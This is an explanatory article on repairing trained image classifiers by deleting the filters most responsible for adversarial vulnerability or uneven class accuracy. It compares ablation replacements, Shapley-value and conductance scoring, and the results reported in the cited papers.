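# Deleting the most responsible neurons to change a classifier's robustness or class balance

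## Neurons, robustness and class balance in a trained classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "good risk" or "bad risk" for a loan applicant. Many image classifiers are neural networks, which consist of many small computing elements called neurons. Training adjusts the neurons' numerical weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. A network that does well on ordinary images can still have serious faults. A change too slight for a person to notice may cause it to misclassify an image, and it may make far more mistakes on some classes, or on some groups of people, than on others. The usual remedy for either fault is more training. A quicker but cruder remedy is to score each neuron by how much it contributes to the fault, then switch off the highest scorers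 and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

### Neurons, filters and output scores

*Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, a set of course notes from Stanford's CS231n, describes a small network that sorts pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and usually passes the sum through a simple function. A layer is a set of neurons at the same stage of the calculation, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer.

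In the simplest design, called fully connected, every neuron takes in every number from the previous layer, so a single first-layer neuron would need 3,072 weights. Image networks use fewer weights by having each neuron cover only a small patch of the picture, say five pixels by five, which with three colours takes 75 weights and a bias. They also reduce the number by having neurons that cover different patches share one set of weights, called a convolutional filter, on the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one corner (an edge, a blotch of colour) is worth detecting in the others. Sliding a filter across the picture gives a 32-by-32 grid of responses, and the example network has twelve filters, so it produces twelve grids. The network then sets negative responses to zero, shrinks each grid to 16 by 16, and feeds the result to a final layer that computes ten output scores, or logits,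 one for each category. The network's answer is the category with the highest score.

Strictly speaking, one filter in this network corresponds to 1,024 neurons, one at each position. They all use the same 76 numbers, so removing the weights of one removes them for all, and the filter is the natural thing to delete. Papers that work on filters often call them neurons anyway. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, use "faulty neuron" for both fully connected neurons and convolutional filters. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, prefer "unit", which covers any single removable part of a network.

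The number of units in a network depends on what counts as a unit. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) count filters as units, finding 2,306 in a network for CIFAR-10 and 22,720 in a larger one for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For a transformer, which is built mainly from large weight matrices, they count each row of a matrix as a unit, for a total of 82,944.

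### Robustness to altered inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier misclassifies it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance, from untargeted attacks, in which any wrong class will do. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) formally defines x + δ, where x is the original image and δ is the alteration, as an adversarial example if the classifier assigns x and x + δ to different classes and δ is small (‖δ‖ ≤ ε).

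The limit ε is the perturbation budget. The size ‖δ‖ is often defined as the largest change to any single value in the image. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1 a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to eight steps. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of financial imaging, sets its budgets on raw pixel values between 0 and 1. Other work applies ε after rescaling the image for the network, so the same ε can permit a different amount of visible change.

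Projected gradient descent is a widely used method for finding δ. It computes which small change to each pixel value would most increase the classifier's error, takes a step in that direction, trims the result back to within the budget, and repeats. The attack in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* takes ten such steps, each a tenth of the budget. The calculation depends on the weights of the particular network being attacked, which matters once somebody changes that network.

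Two figures summarise how a classifier fares. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unaltered test images that it gets right, in other words its accuracy at a budget of zero. The attack success rate is the share of altered images on which the attacker obtains the wrong answer he wanted. For a target class t, Sun and colleagues write it as

attack success rate = (attacked images that the network classifies as t) / (all attacked images),

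and for adversarial attacks they use only images that the network classified correctly beforehand. Otherwise the attacker would get credit for mistakes that the network was making already.

A network can have a low attack success rate and still misclassify most of the altered images. Suppose an attacker alters 100 pictures to pass for airplanes, and the network labels 70 of them "airplane", 15 as some other wrong class, and 15 correctly. The attack success rate is 70%, and the accuracy on altered images is 15%. If a repair made the network label those 70 pictures "frog", also wrongly, the success rate would fall to zero but the accuracy would stay at 15%.

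### Balance across classes and groups

Overall accuracy has a similar weakness, because it can hide poor performance on a single class. Suppose a hypothetical classifier is tested on 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and gets 900 right. Its overall accuracy is 90%, even if it recognizes only 50 of the 100 cats, because it gets 850 of the other 900 images right, an average of about 94%. Per-class accuracy, which is measured separately on the examples of each class, shows the 50% for cats. Overall accuracy can also hide the damage done by a repair. A change that raises accuracy on cats from 50% to 80% but lowers accuracy on trucks from 94% to 44% reduces overall accuracy only from 90% to 88%.

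Real classifiers can be much more uneven. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, report that ResNet-50, a standard network, reaches 100% accuracy on its best ImageNet class and 16% on its worst. They treat ImageNet as a class-balanced dataset, so a shortage of training examples does not explain the gap. They find that the network's internal representations vary more from image to image within the hard classes than within the easy ones. "Class balance" here therefore refers to how evenly accuracy is spread across classes, which can be very uneven even when the training data are balanced. With 1,000 classes of equal size, accuracy on one class could fall from 100% to zero while lowering overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

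A classifier sometimes does poorly on one group within a class, usually defined by combining the class with some attribute. An example is waterbirds photographed over land, when most waterbirds in the training set appear over water. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on whichever group does worst. Shah and colleagues started from two networks, one with an average accuracy of 87% on Waterbirds, a benchmark built around this mismatch, and one with 96% on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. Their worst-group accuracies were 64% and 47%, respectively. Worst-group accuracy also depends on which examples make up the group. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one training method had slightly better worst-group accuracy than its competitor on the original data, but its accuracy dropped by about 34.7% when the composition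 of the minority group shifted.

### The procedure

Targeted deletion follows the same five steps whichever fault it addresses:

1. Choose a measure of the behaviour to change, such as the attack success rate or the accuracy on cats.
2. Score every unit for its contribution to that measure.
3. Delete the top k units, that is, the k with the most extreme scores in the unwanted direction, by fixing their outputs or weights at a value that carries no information about the image.
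4. Measure the target behaviour again.
5. Measure everything else: clean accuracy, the other classes, the other groups.

The researcher chooses the number k. Shah and colleagues suggest doing this by cross-validation, which means trying several values on data set aside for the purpose. The images used for scoring should differ from those used for the final measurement. Bau and colleagues rank units on training images and measure the effect of deletion on held-out ones, because a unit can rank highest partly by chance in a particular sample.

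Step 4 is harder than it looks when the target is adversarial vulnerability. Images that fooled the old network may fail to fool the edited one only because the attacker computed them for the old one. An adaptive attack, which the attacker computes afresh with knowledge of the change, is a much stronger test. NIST describes a history of published defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, and cites work that circumvented 13 of them.

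Step 5 needs accuracy for each class as well as overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) deleted units one at a time and recorded the drop in accuracy overall and for each class. Deleting a single unit seldom reduced overall accuracy much, but it significantly reduced accuracy on some classes.

### How deletion differs from pruning and from retraining

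Engineers also delete parts of networks to make them smaller and faster, which is called pruning. In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li, Kadav and Durdanovic (2016) removed filters that had little effect on accuracy, reduced the computation in two CIFAR-10 networks by up to 34% and 38%, and recovered close to the original accuracy by retraining. Pruning of this kind removes the lowest-ranked units and succeeds if the network's behaviour stays the same. Targeted deletion is meant to change one behaviour without changing the others, so it removes the highest-ranked units. It may save no computation, because a deleted unit can stay in place with its output fixed.

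Pruning usually involves retraining, which *Pruning Filters while Training for Efficiently Optimizing Deep Learning Networks* (2020) describes as taking substantial time and energy. The paper's method instead prunes gradually during training, and it loses almost no accuracy on CIFAR-10 even at pruning rates of around 80%. In both cases, training adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for what was removed, which helps if the aim is a smaller network but makes the effect of the deletion itself hard to see. When researchers delete units and hold every other weight fixed, any difference in behaviour comes from the deletion.

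Retraining can also target the faults directly. In adversarial training, engineers generate adversarial examples throughout training and add them, correctly labelled, to the training data. NIST counts this among the most promising defences, though it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean data. For uneven classes, Zhu and colleagues change the training objective to give hard classes a larger margin between the score for the right class and the highest score for a wrong one. These methods can work well without identifying the neurons at fault. Sun and colleagues locate suspicious neurons much as a deletion study would, but then search for better weights for those neurons instead of switching them off.

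Deletion is a crude way to edit a model by comparison, and Shah and colleagues write that it is probably not the most effective. They used only deletion partly to test whether their scores were useful in practice, and partly to see whether large networks respond to gradient-free editing.

### The claim that a few filters are responsible

Ghorbani and Zou (2020) made a stronger case for deletion in *Neuron Shapley*. They argued that a small number of filters account for a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples, and that a small number account for its biased errors. They scored each filter by its Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. Their method works with any performance measure that can be computed from the network. They tested the first claim on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 filters, and the second on a different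 network, with 2,976 filters, that identified gender from photographs of faces. Deleting the filters most responsible cut the original attack's success rate almost to zero in the first network and raised accuracy on Black women's faces by 27 points in the second, with some loss of ordinary accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou presented this as a fast way to repair a model without retraining, especially useful to people who lack the training data, but conceded that an attacker who knew which filters were gone could still defeat the edited network.

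This claim requires two things. The first is that the change is selective, and definitions of selectivity vary in strictness. Sun and colleagues count a repair as successful if the fault falls below a set threshold and clean accuracy drops by no more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of two points, the invented repair that ruined accuracy on trucks would pass. Shah and colleagues use a stricter measure. They compare the network's outputs before and after the edit on a set of reference examples and average the absolute changes, so gains on cats cannot cancel losses on trucks. But because this measure is still an average, heavy damage to one class in a thousand would barely change it.

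The other claim is that the behaviour is located in the deleted units. A successful deletion does not establish this without further evidence. If deleting one filter from the small CIFAR-10 network ruins its accuracy on cats, the filter may respond to something peculiar to cats, or to fine edges that the network uses for every class but that matter most for cats. If the deletion changes nothing, the filter may have no part in recognising cats, or another filter may carry the same information.

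## Ways to remove a neuron from a network

Deleting a unit means replacing its output with something else. The next layer takes a weighted sum of the outputs before it, so leaving a unit out of that sum is the same as setting its output to zero. Other replacements are possible, and papers do not always make clear which one they use. Ghorbani and Zou write that they "zero out" filters, but they fix each filter's output at its mean over a set of validation images. They chose the mean because it blocks the information passing through the filter while preserving the average signal from that layer, which zeros would change.

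### The replacements in use

Zero ablation sets either a unit's output or its weights to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set outputs to zero, whereas Shah and colleagues set the weights of a filter, or of a row in a transformer's weight matrix, to zero. The two methods can have different effects. In the ResNets that Shah and colleagues edited, each filter is followed by batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored average, rescales the result and adds a learned constant, so a filter with zero weights still passes on a fixed number that may not be zero.

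Mean ablation, Ghorbani and Zou's method, replaces a neuron's output with its average over many inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the neuron's output on another input chosen at random. For example, a researcher might run the network on a picture of a truck, record the neuron's output, and substitute that value when the network classifies a picture of a cat. Language model researchers often choose the other input deliberately, such as the same sentence with different names. This is called counterfactual ablation.

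The last option is to freeze the output at some other constant. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, look for the constant that keeps the model's outputs as close as possible, on average, to what they were before. They start from the mean and improve on it by gradient descent, which is also used to train networks. IDNN, an earlier repair method that Sun and colleagues compare with their own, freezes the outputs of the neurons it identifies as faulty.

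In all of these methods except counterfactual ablation, the replacement contains no information about the current input. Li and Janson call this total ablation. Adding random noise to a unit's output, or halving the output, lets some information through, so this is only partial ablation.

### A worked example

Suppose an earlier unit has output a, which averages 3, and a later unit computes ReLU(2a − 5), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Mean ablation sets a to 3, so the later unit outputs ReLU(2 × 3 − 5) = 1. Zeroing sets a to 0, so the later unit outputs ReLU(−5) = 0.

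Now suppose that a is 3 for every image. The earlier unit then carries no information about the image, and mean ablation changes nothing, but zeroing still switches the later unit off. This matters more if the later unit also has other inputs. Before the deletion, it was active whenever those other inputs added up to more than −1. After zeroing, they have to add up to more than 5, so the later unit may stop passing on information that never came from the deleted unit.

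Engineers can safely remove a constant unit by adding its mean contribution to the biases of the next layer, as *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) explains. Here, that changes the later unit's bias from −5 to −5 + 2 × 3 = 1. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) applies the same correction to neurons whose output varies only a little.

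The mean is less obviously right when the output varies a lot. Suppose a is 1 for half the images and 5 for the other half, so the later unit outputs 0 for half of them and 5 for the rest. The table gives the average squared change in the later unit's output after each kind of deletion.

| Replacement | Value given to a | Later unit's output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
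| Resampled | 1 or 5, at random | 0 or 5 | 12.5 |
| Mean | 3 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Best constant | 3.75 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

The best constant is higher than the mean because ReLU cuts off the negative value. Li and Janson show that, for squared error, the mean is the best constant if the rest of the calculation is linear in the unit's output, so that equal changes in that output always have equal effects. Real networks contain many ReLUs and other nonlinear functions, so the mean can be a poor choice.

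### Why ablation is not removal

In the second version of the example, a is never 0, 3 or 3.75 on a real image. Training adjusted the later unit's weights only for the values that did occur, so the unit may not behave sensibly at others. Shah and colleagues argue, under the heading "Ablation is not removal", that setting weights or outputs to zero leaves the component in the network and systematically pushes later activations away from their usual values.

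Resampling gives a neuron only values that it actually produces, but it can still create combinations of values that never occur. Li and Janson observe that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's output almost exactly. If one filter's response is taken from an image of a truck while all its neighbours are responding to a cat, the next layer receives a pattern that no photograph would produce. By this standard, nearly any change to an internal neuron takes the network outside its training range.

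Li and Janson distinguish two ways that ablation can do damage. The first is deletion, which removes information the network was using. The second, which they call spoofing, occurs when the replacement value supplies false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one, or as something unlike anything in its training. In their example, a classifier has only two possible inputs, each with its own label, and depends on a single component to tell them apart. If the component's information disappeared, the classifier ought to give each label a probability of one half. If a researcher instead replaces the component's output with its output for the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label. This error is far worse, even though the classifier has lost the same information in both cases.

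One way to make zero a neutral value is to train the network with dropout, which sets random units to zero throughout training. But this produces a different network, usually with more redundancy (several units carrying the same information), so it does not help anyone trying to understand or repair the original. When Ghorbani and Zou trained a second face classifier with dropout on its filters, its accuracy was 95%, compared with 98% for the first, and its filters' Shapley values were more concentrated around zero.

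### Whether the ranking of units depends on the replacement

The replacement value often does damage of its own, at least in language models, where most of the comparisons have been made. Li and Janson deleted 156 components of GPT-2-small, an early language model, one at a time. These were its attention heads, which move information between words, and its fully connected blocks. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zeroing, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Since all four methods remove the same information, the extra damage must come from the replacement values.

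The order of the components changed too. Li and Janson measured the rank correlation between each method's ranking and the one from counterfactual ablation, where 1 means the orders are identical. It was 0.59 for zeroing, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. Counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard, but with a correlation of 0.59, the top-ranked components could easily differ.

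The choice between mean ablation and zeroing matters much less when a unit's average output is close to zero, because the two are then nearly the same operation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the performance drops from the two methods across a range of grammatical tests. The correlation was at least 0.988 in five language models whose average activations were tiny, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages were often well away from zero. These figures compare the damage to each kind of grammar, so they do not directly show whether the ranking of individual units would change.

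A large enough effect can also appear whichever replacement is used. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a language model learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Deleting a group of attention heads always returned it to ordinary addition, whichever of three replacements the researchers used. The replacement also affects the result less when researchers delete a few units than when they keep a few and replace everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the choice between zero, mean and resampled values changed the result by seven percentage points when the researchers deleted the selected components, and by thirty when they kept only those.

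There is less evidence for image classifiers, and some of it goes against the worked example. Morcos and colleagues deleted growing numbers of filters from networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that zeroing did significantly less damage than mean ablation. They do not explain why, but their networks used ReLUs, and a ReLU unit that outputs zero on most images has a positive mean that it may rarely output. Shah and colleagues rescored the filters of a CIFAR-10 network by halving their activations instead of zeroing them. The scores were similar and also predicted the effects of zeroing. This gives some support to scores based on zeroing, but halving moves an output in the same direction as zeroing, so a comparison with mean ablation would have been a harder test.

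No single replacement value suits every purpose. Optimal ablation is arguably the best way to measure how much a network relies on a unit, because it adds the least damage of its own. Someone repairing a classifier, however, wants to change its behaviour and may not mind if part of the improvement comes from the replacement value. The source of the improvement does matter if they then claim that the deleted units caused the fault. Repeating the deletion with a different replacement value is an easy way to check that claim.

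### Choosing how many units to delete

The number of deleted units, k, varies widely even between similar networks. Shah and colleagues deleted 26 filters from their CelebA classifier and 210 from their Waterbirds classifier, each of which had 22,720 filters. They chose each number by tracking worst-group accuracy on a validation set as k increased. Ghorbani and Zou deleted 16 filters in their adversarial experiment. They also use k to mean the number of top filters that their scoring algorithm is meant to identify reliably, which they set to 100.

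The value of k has to be large enough to remove the fault without doing too much damage to everything else. Shah and colleagues found that deleting 1% of a CIFAR-10 network's filters at random reduced its accuracy only slightly, but deleting 15% reduced accuracy considerably in their ResNets. The vision transformer they tested lost much less accuracy at 15%, so a safe value of k for one design may be unsafe for another.

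As with scoring, the images used to choose k should differ from those in the final test. If the weakest group has 100 test images and the network's true accuracy on such images is 80%, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about four percentage points by chance. A researcher who tries twenty values of k and reports the best result on those 100 images will tend to pick a value that was lucky, and this bias grows with the number of subsets tried. A clean design uses one set of data for scoring the units, a second for choosing k, and a third that stays untouched until the end. Ghorbani and Zou split ImageNet's 50,000 released validation images into halves for validation and testing, and Sun and colleagues split their adversarial examples into a repair set and a test set.

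The same caution applies to the replacement values, since researchers also estimate them from data. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find important components, fits the constants for optimal ablation on a training set and stops once they no longer improve results on a validation set.

### Recomputing the scores

Deleting the top k units from a single ranking assumes that each unit's score stays the same as others are deleted. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time, and deleting either unit A or unit B reduces this to 40%. Each scores 50 points, which puts both at the top of the list. But if both pass the same misleading signal to a third unit that needs input from both, deleting the pair might still leave the rate at 40%, and the second deletion may reduce clean accuracy. Recomputing the scores after deleting A would lower B's score, so another unit could be deleted instead.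 A unit that scored low at first can also become important if it starts to compensate for a deleted one.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how much this matters in GPT-2-small by trying to find backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when others stop working. It scored each ranking of heads by the chance that it placed a real backup above another head, so guessing would score 0.5. Rankings based on deleting heads one at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value. A ranking that accounted for other deletions scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four replacements tested, so it was more accurate and less sensitive to the choice. Backup heads especially favour this kind of ranking, because by definition their importance shows only when other heads are missing.

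Measuring every filter's effect directly takes a lot of computation. Testing 22,720 filters one at a time takes 22,720 evaluations of the network, and repeating this before each of 26 deletions would take about 590,000. Shah and colleagues instead estimate every filter's score from many random deletions, each of which removes 5% of the filters (1,136 in the larger ResNets). Ghorbani and Zou's Shapley values average a filter's effect over many combinations of the others. Both methods average over interactions between filters, so a filter's score may differ from its effect after a particular set of deletions. Shah and colleagues found that their scores predicted best when the number of deleted units was close to the number used in scoring, yet the edits that repaired the CelebA and Waterbirds classifiers removed far fewer than 1,136. A practical compromise is to delete a few units at a time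 and recompute the scores between batches.

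## Scoring neurons for responsibility

Choosing which units to delete requires an attribution score for each one, a number that estimates how much the unit contributes to the chosen measure of behaviour. The scores that take the least computation require no deletions. Filters can be ranked by the size of their weights or by how strongly they respond to images, and Ghorbani and Zou compared their own ranking with both. These simple scores can be poor guides. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. They found almost no correlation between the size of a neuron's weights and its contribution to accuracy when a network had only about as many neurons as the task required and training did not penalise large weights. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) point out in *How Important Is a Neuron?* that a ReLU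 unit never outputs a negative number. The strength of its response therefore does not show whether it supports the network's answer or counts against it.

### Leave-one-out

The obvious alternative is to delete each unit in turn and record what happens. Let N be the set of all units, and let V(S) be the network's performance when the units in the subset S are intact and all the others are ablated. V can be any measure, including an unwanted one such as the attack success rate. The leave-one-out score of unit i is then

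V(N) − V(N without i).

Leave-one-out takes one evaluation per unit and is easy to interpret, but it fails when units are redundant. Suppose units A and B carry the same information, which adds 40 points of accuracy as long as at least one of them is intact, and unit C adds another 20, for a total of 60. Deleting either A or B alone leaves accuracy at 60 because the other is still there. The leave-one-out scores are therefore 0 for A, 0 for B and 20 for C, and a researcher looking for the main source of the network's accuracy would wrongly pick C.

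### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s, avoids this by measuring a unit's effect in the company of every possible subset of the others. For a network of n units, the value of unit i is

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|).

The sum runs over every subset S of the other units. The difference in square brackets is the change in performance when unit i joins S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets the same size as S. The formula averages the unit's effect over all subsets of a given size, then averages the results over all sizes.

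There is an equivalent definition that is easier to calculate with. Start with every unit ablated, restore the units one at a time in a random order, and note how much performance changes when unit i returns. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. With three units there are six:

| Order of return | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 0 | 20 |
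| A, C, B | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Each unit gets 20, so A and B share the credit for the information they duplicate. The three scores add up to 60, whereas the leave-one-out scores added up to only 20. These scores are still not enough to choose which units to delete, because all three are tied even though deleting A and B causes a 40-point drop and deleting A and C causes only a 20-point drop.

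Ghorbani and Zou chose the Shapley value for its mathematical properties. A unit gets a score of zero if it never changes performance, whichever other units are present. Two units that are interchangeable in every subset get equal scores. If the performance measure is the sum of two others, each unit's score is the sum of its scores on those two. They used this last property, additivity, in their adversarial experiment, where the performance measure V was the attack success rate minus clean accuracy, so a filter's score was its contribution to the attack minus its contribution to clean accuracy.

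Dixit and colleagues list a fourth property, efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the total being shared. The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties. Strictly, the total is V(N) − V(∅), the difference between the intact network and one with every unit ablated. Ghorbani and Zou write it as V(N) alone. Omitting V(∅) makes little difference on ImageNet, where guessing is right for about one image in a thousand, but it matters for a classifier with two classes.

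Without the efficiency axiom, other rules would qualify, including the Banzhaf value. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) explains that the Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, while the Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight. Most subsets of a large set contain close to half its members, and Ghorbani and Zou found that Inception-v3 stopped working after losing a random 10% of its filters. Nearly every term in a Banzhaf average for a large network would therefore compare two networks that don't work.

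These properties make the Shapley value a fair way to divide credit. It is less clear whether a fair share of the credit is the same as importance, and *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes that interpretation as ambiguous and contested.

### Interactions lost in the average

Suppose a network has two units, and its performance is 1 when both or neither are present and 0 when only one is. This could happen if each unit introduced an error that the other cancelled. Starting with neither unit, adding the first lowers performance from 1 to 0, and adding the second raises it back to 1. Each unit is first in half of the orders, so both Shapley values are zero. Yet deleting either unit from the intact network lowers performance from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out correctly gives each unit a score of 1.

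Ghorbani and Zou describe almost the same pair of neurons to illustrate how their formula accounts for interactions. The formula does include every combination, but the effects cancel when it averages them. A reviewer of their paper made the general point that although a unit with no effect must have a Shapley value of zero, a unit with that value may still have a significant role.

The Shapley value still reflects some interactions between units, even though it averages over the orders in which they are restored. *Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the number of sources that can each supply a piece of information alone from the number whose individual loss would make it unavailable. For three identical copies, these numbers are three and zero. If any two of three sources are enough but no single one is, both numbers are zero. In a network that works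 whenever at least two of its three units are intact, deleting one unit from the full network therefore changes nothing, and neither does restoring one to an empty network. Each unit's Shapley value is still 1/3, because each is the second to be restored, and so makes the network work again, in a third of the orders.

### The truncated bandit algorithm

Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters and therefore 2¹⁷²¹⁶ subsets, far too many to test. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values from random orders, with two shortcuts that save most of the work:

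1. Put the units in a random order and measure the performance of the intact network.
2. Delete the units one after another in that order, without restoring any. The drop in performance at each deletion is one sample of that unit's contribution.
3. Stop when performance falls below a threshold, which was 20% accuracy for Inception-v3. The network is now effectively dead, so all the units that remain get a contribution of zero for this order.
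4. Update the average contribution of each unit and a confidence interval around it.
5. Find the k-th largest average. In the next round, sample only those units whose confidence interval contains that number, allowing for a small tolerance.
6. Repeat with new random orders until no interval contains the k-th largest average.

Deleting units in random order gives the same average as restoring them in random order, since a random order read backwards is also random. The fifth step makes this a bandit algorithm, named after the problem of a gambler who has to find the best-paying slot machines in as few plays as possible. Once a filter is clearly inside or outside the top 100, it needs no more trials, so the remaining trials go to filters near the boundary. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) has since adapted the method to networks that learn a series of tasks. *Structured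 Neuron Pruning in Deep Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) uses bandits for the simpler job of finding which single neurons a network can most safely lose.

Ghorbani and Zou compared their algorithm with plain sampling on SqueezeNet, their face classifier. The bandit step needed on average 8.7% as many samples, and stopping early saved roughly another factor of ten. The scores hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.988 between the two sets. This is good evidence that the shortcuts are safe, at least in a network of 2,976 filters, though another reviewer complained that the paper gave no theoretical guarantee for them.

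The method still takes a lot of computation. Scoring Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ghorbani and Zou give the total as about 45 million passes through the network, each on a batch of 128 images. But they multiply 3,000 orders by fewer than 1,500 deletions in most of them, which comes to no more than about 4.5 million passes.

The scores identified filters that the network depends on. Deleting the ten filters with the highest scores for overall accuracy reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and deleting the top 20 reduced it to 8%.

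### Redundancy in a large network

The Shapley value handles redundancy less well in a large, fragile network than in the three-unit example. Suppose A, B and C belong to a network that stops working once a tenth of its units are gone, roughly as Inception-v3 does. A is deleted before that point in only a tenth of the random orders, and in those orders its deletion matters only if B is already gone, which happens on average 5% of the time. A's Shapley value is therefore 0.1 × 0.05 × 40 = 0.2. Deleting C always loses 20 points while the network still works, so C's value is 0.1 × 20 = 2. Units that tied in the small network now differ by a factor of ten, and A and B could easily miss the top of the list.

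By the same arithmetic, the cancelling pair is a smaller problem. While the network still works, each unit's partner is present about 95% of the time, so each unit's value is 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.09, close to the 0.1 of a unit that the network cannot work without. In a network like this, Shapley values are much more similar to leave-one-out scores than the formula suggests.

Shapley values may still work better in practice than leave-one-out scores. When Ghorbani and Zou looked for filters that matter to a particular class, deleting the filters with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy on that class more than deleting those with the highest leave-one-out scores. Noise may be part of the reason. They scored each class on 25 images, so accuracy could change only in steps of four percentage points, and deleting a single filter from an intact network would often leave accuracy unchanged.

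A more direct way to find redundant units is to delete the main ones and score the rest again. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the study of backup heads in GPT-2-small, compares each head's effect after the deletion with its effect in the intact model. Without this comparison, the method's chance of ranking a real backup above a non-backup head fell from 0.941 to 0.758. The comparison helps because it separates backups from heads that matter in both conditions.

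### Neuron conductance

Other methods use gradients instead of deletions. A unit's gradient is the rate at which the network's output changes when the unit's output changes slightly, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all units. A gradient describes only small changes. Suppose a unit outputs twice its input, and the next stage passes the result on but caps it at 1. When the input is 1, the unit outputs 2 and the final output is 1. The unit's gradient is zero because a slight change would leave its output above the cap, but setting its output to 0 would reduce the final output to 0.

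Neuron conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, deals with this by adding up gradients along a path. It starts from an uninformative input, such as a black image, and changes it gradually into the real one. At each step it multiplies the gradient for the unit by the change in the unit's output since the last step:

conductance of y ≈ Σ (gradient of the output with respect to y) × (change in y).

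In the example, the gradient is 1 while the unit's output rises from 0 to 1, and 0 after that, so the conductance is 1. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the difference between the network's output for the real image and its output for the black image.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 ImageNet images by deleting filters from a network that had 5,484 of them. For each image, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance and deleted them one at a time. The correlation between conductance and the resulting drop in the predicted class's score was 0.79. The correlation was higher for the product of gradient and activation, at 0.92, but they argue that deleting single filters artificially favours that measure. Deleting filters in order of conductance changed the network's answer after 3.7 deletions on average. These rankings were specific to each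 image, so finding the filters responsible for a general fault requires averaging the scores over many images.

The original definition of conductance tracks the effect of every pixel on every unit. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved that it is equivalent to the simpler formula above, which needs only standard gradient calculations. They also tested how well the scores predict the effect of deleting many neurons at once, by removing a tenth of the neurons in a layer of a digit classifier. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 256 for conductance and 146 for DeepLIFT, an older method that traces differences from a reference image back through the network. DeepLIFT took 15 seconds and conductance took 564. Deep SHAP, which Sun and colleagues use to locate suspicious neurons before repairing them,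 combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values.

### Shapley values against conductance

Ghorbani and Zou compared their method with conductance in four deletion experiments, and it came out ahead in all of them.

| Experiment | Shapley value | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters deleted to reduce Inception-v3 to chance accuracy | 30 | 59 |
| Accuracy on the class "carousel" after deleting the top 10 filters | 20% | 64% |
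| Accuracy on "carousel" after deleting the top 20 | 8% | 40% |
| Filters deleted to stop the original adversarial attack | 16 | 20 |
| Clean accuracy after stopping that attack (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% |
| Accuracy on a balanced set of faces after deleting harmful filters (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |

On the face dataset, which represents men and women with lighter and darker skin equally, conductance also required deleting more filters, 105 in all.

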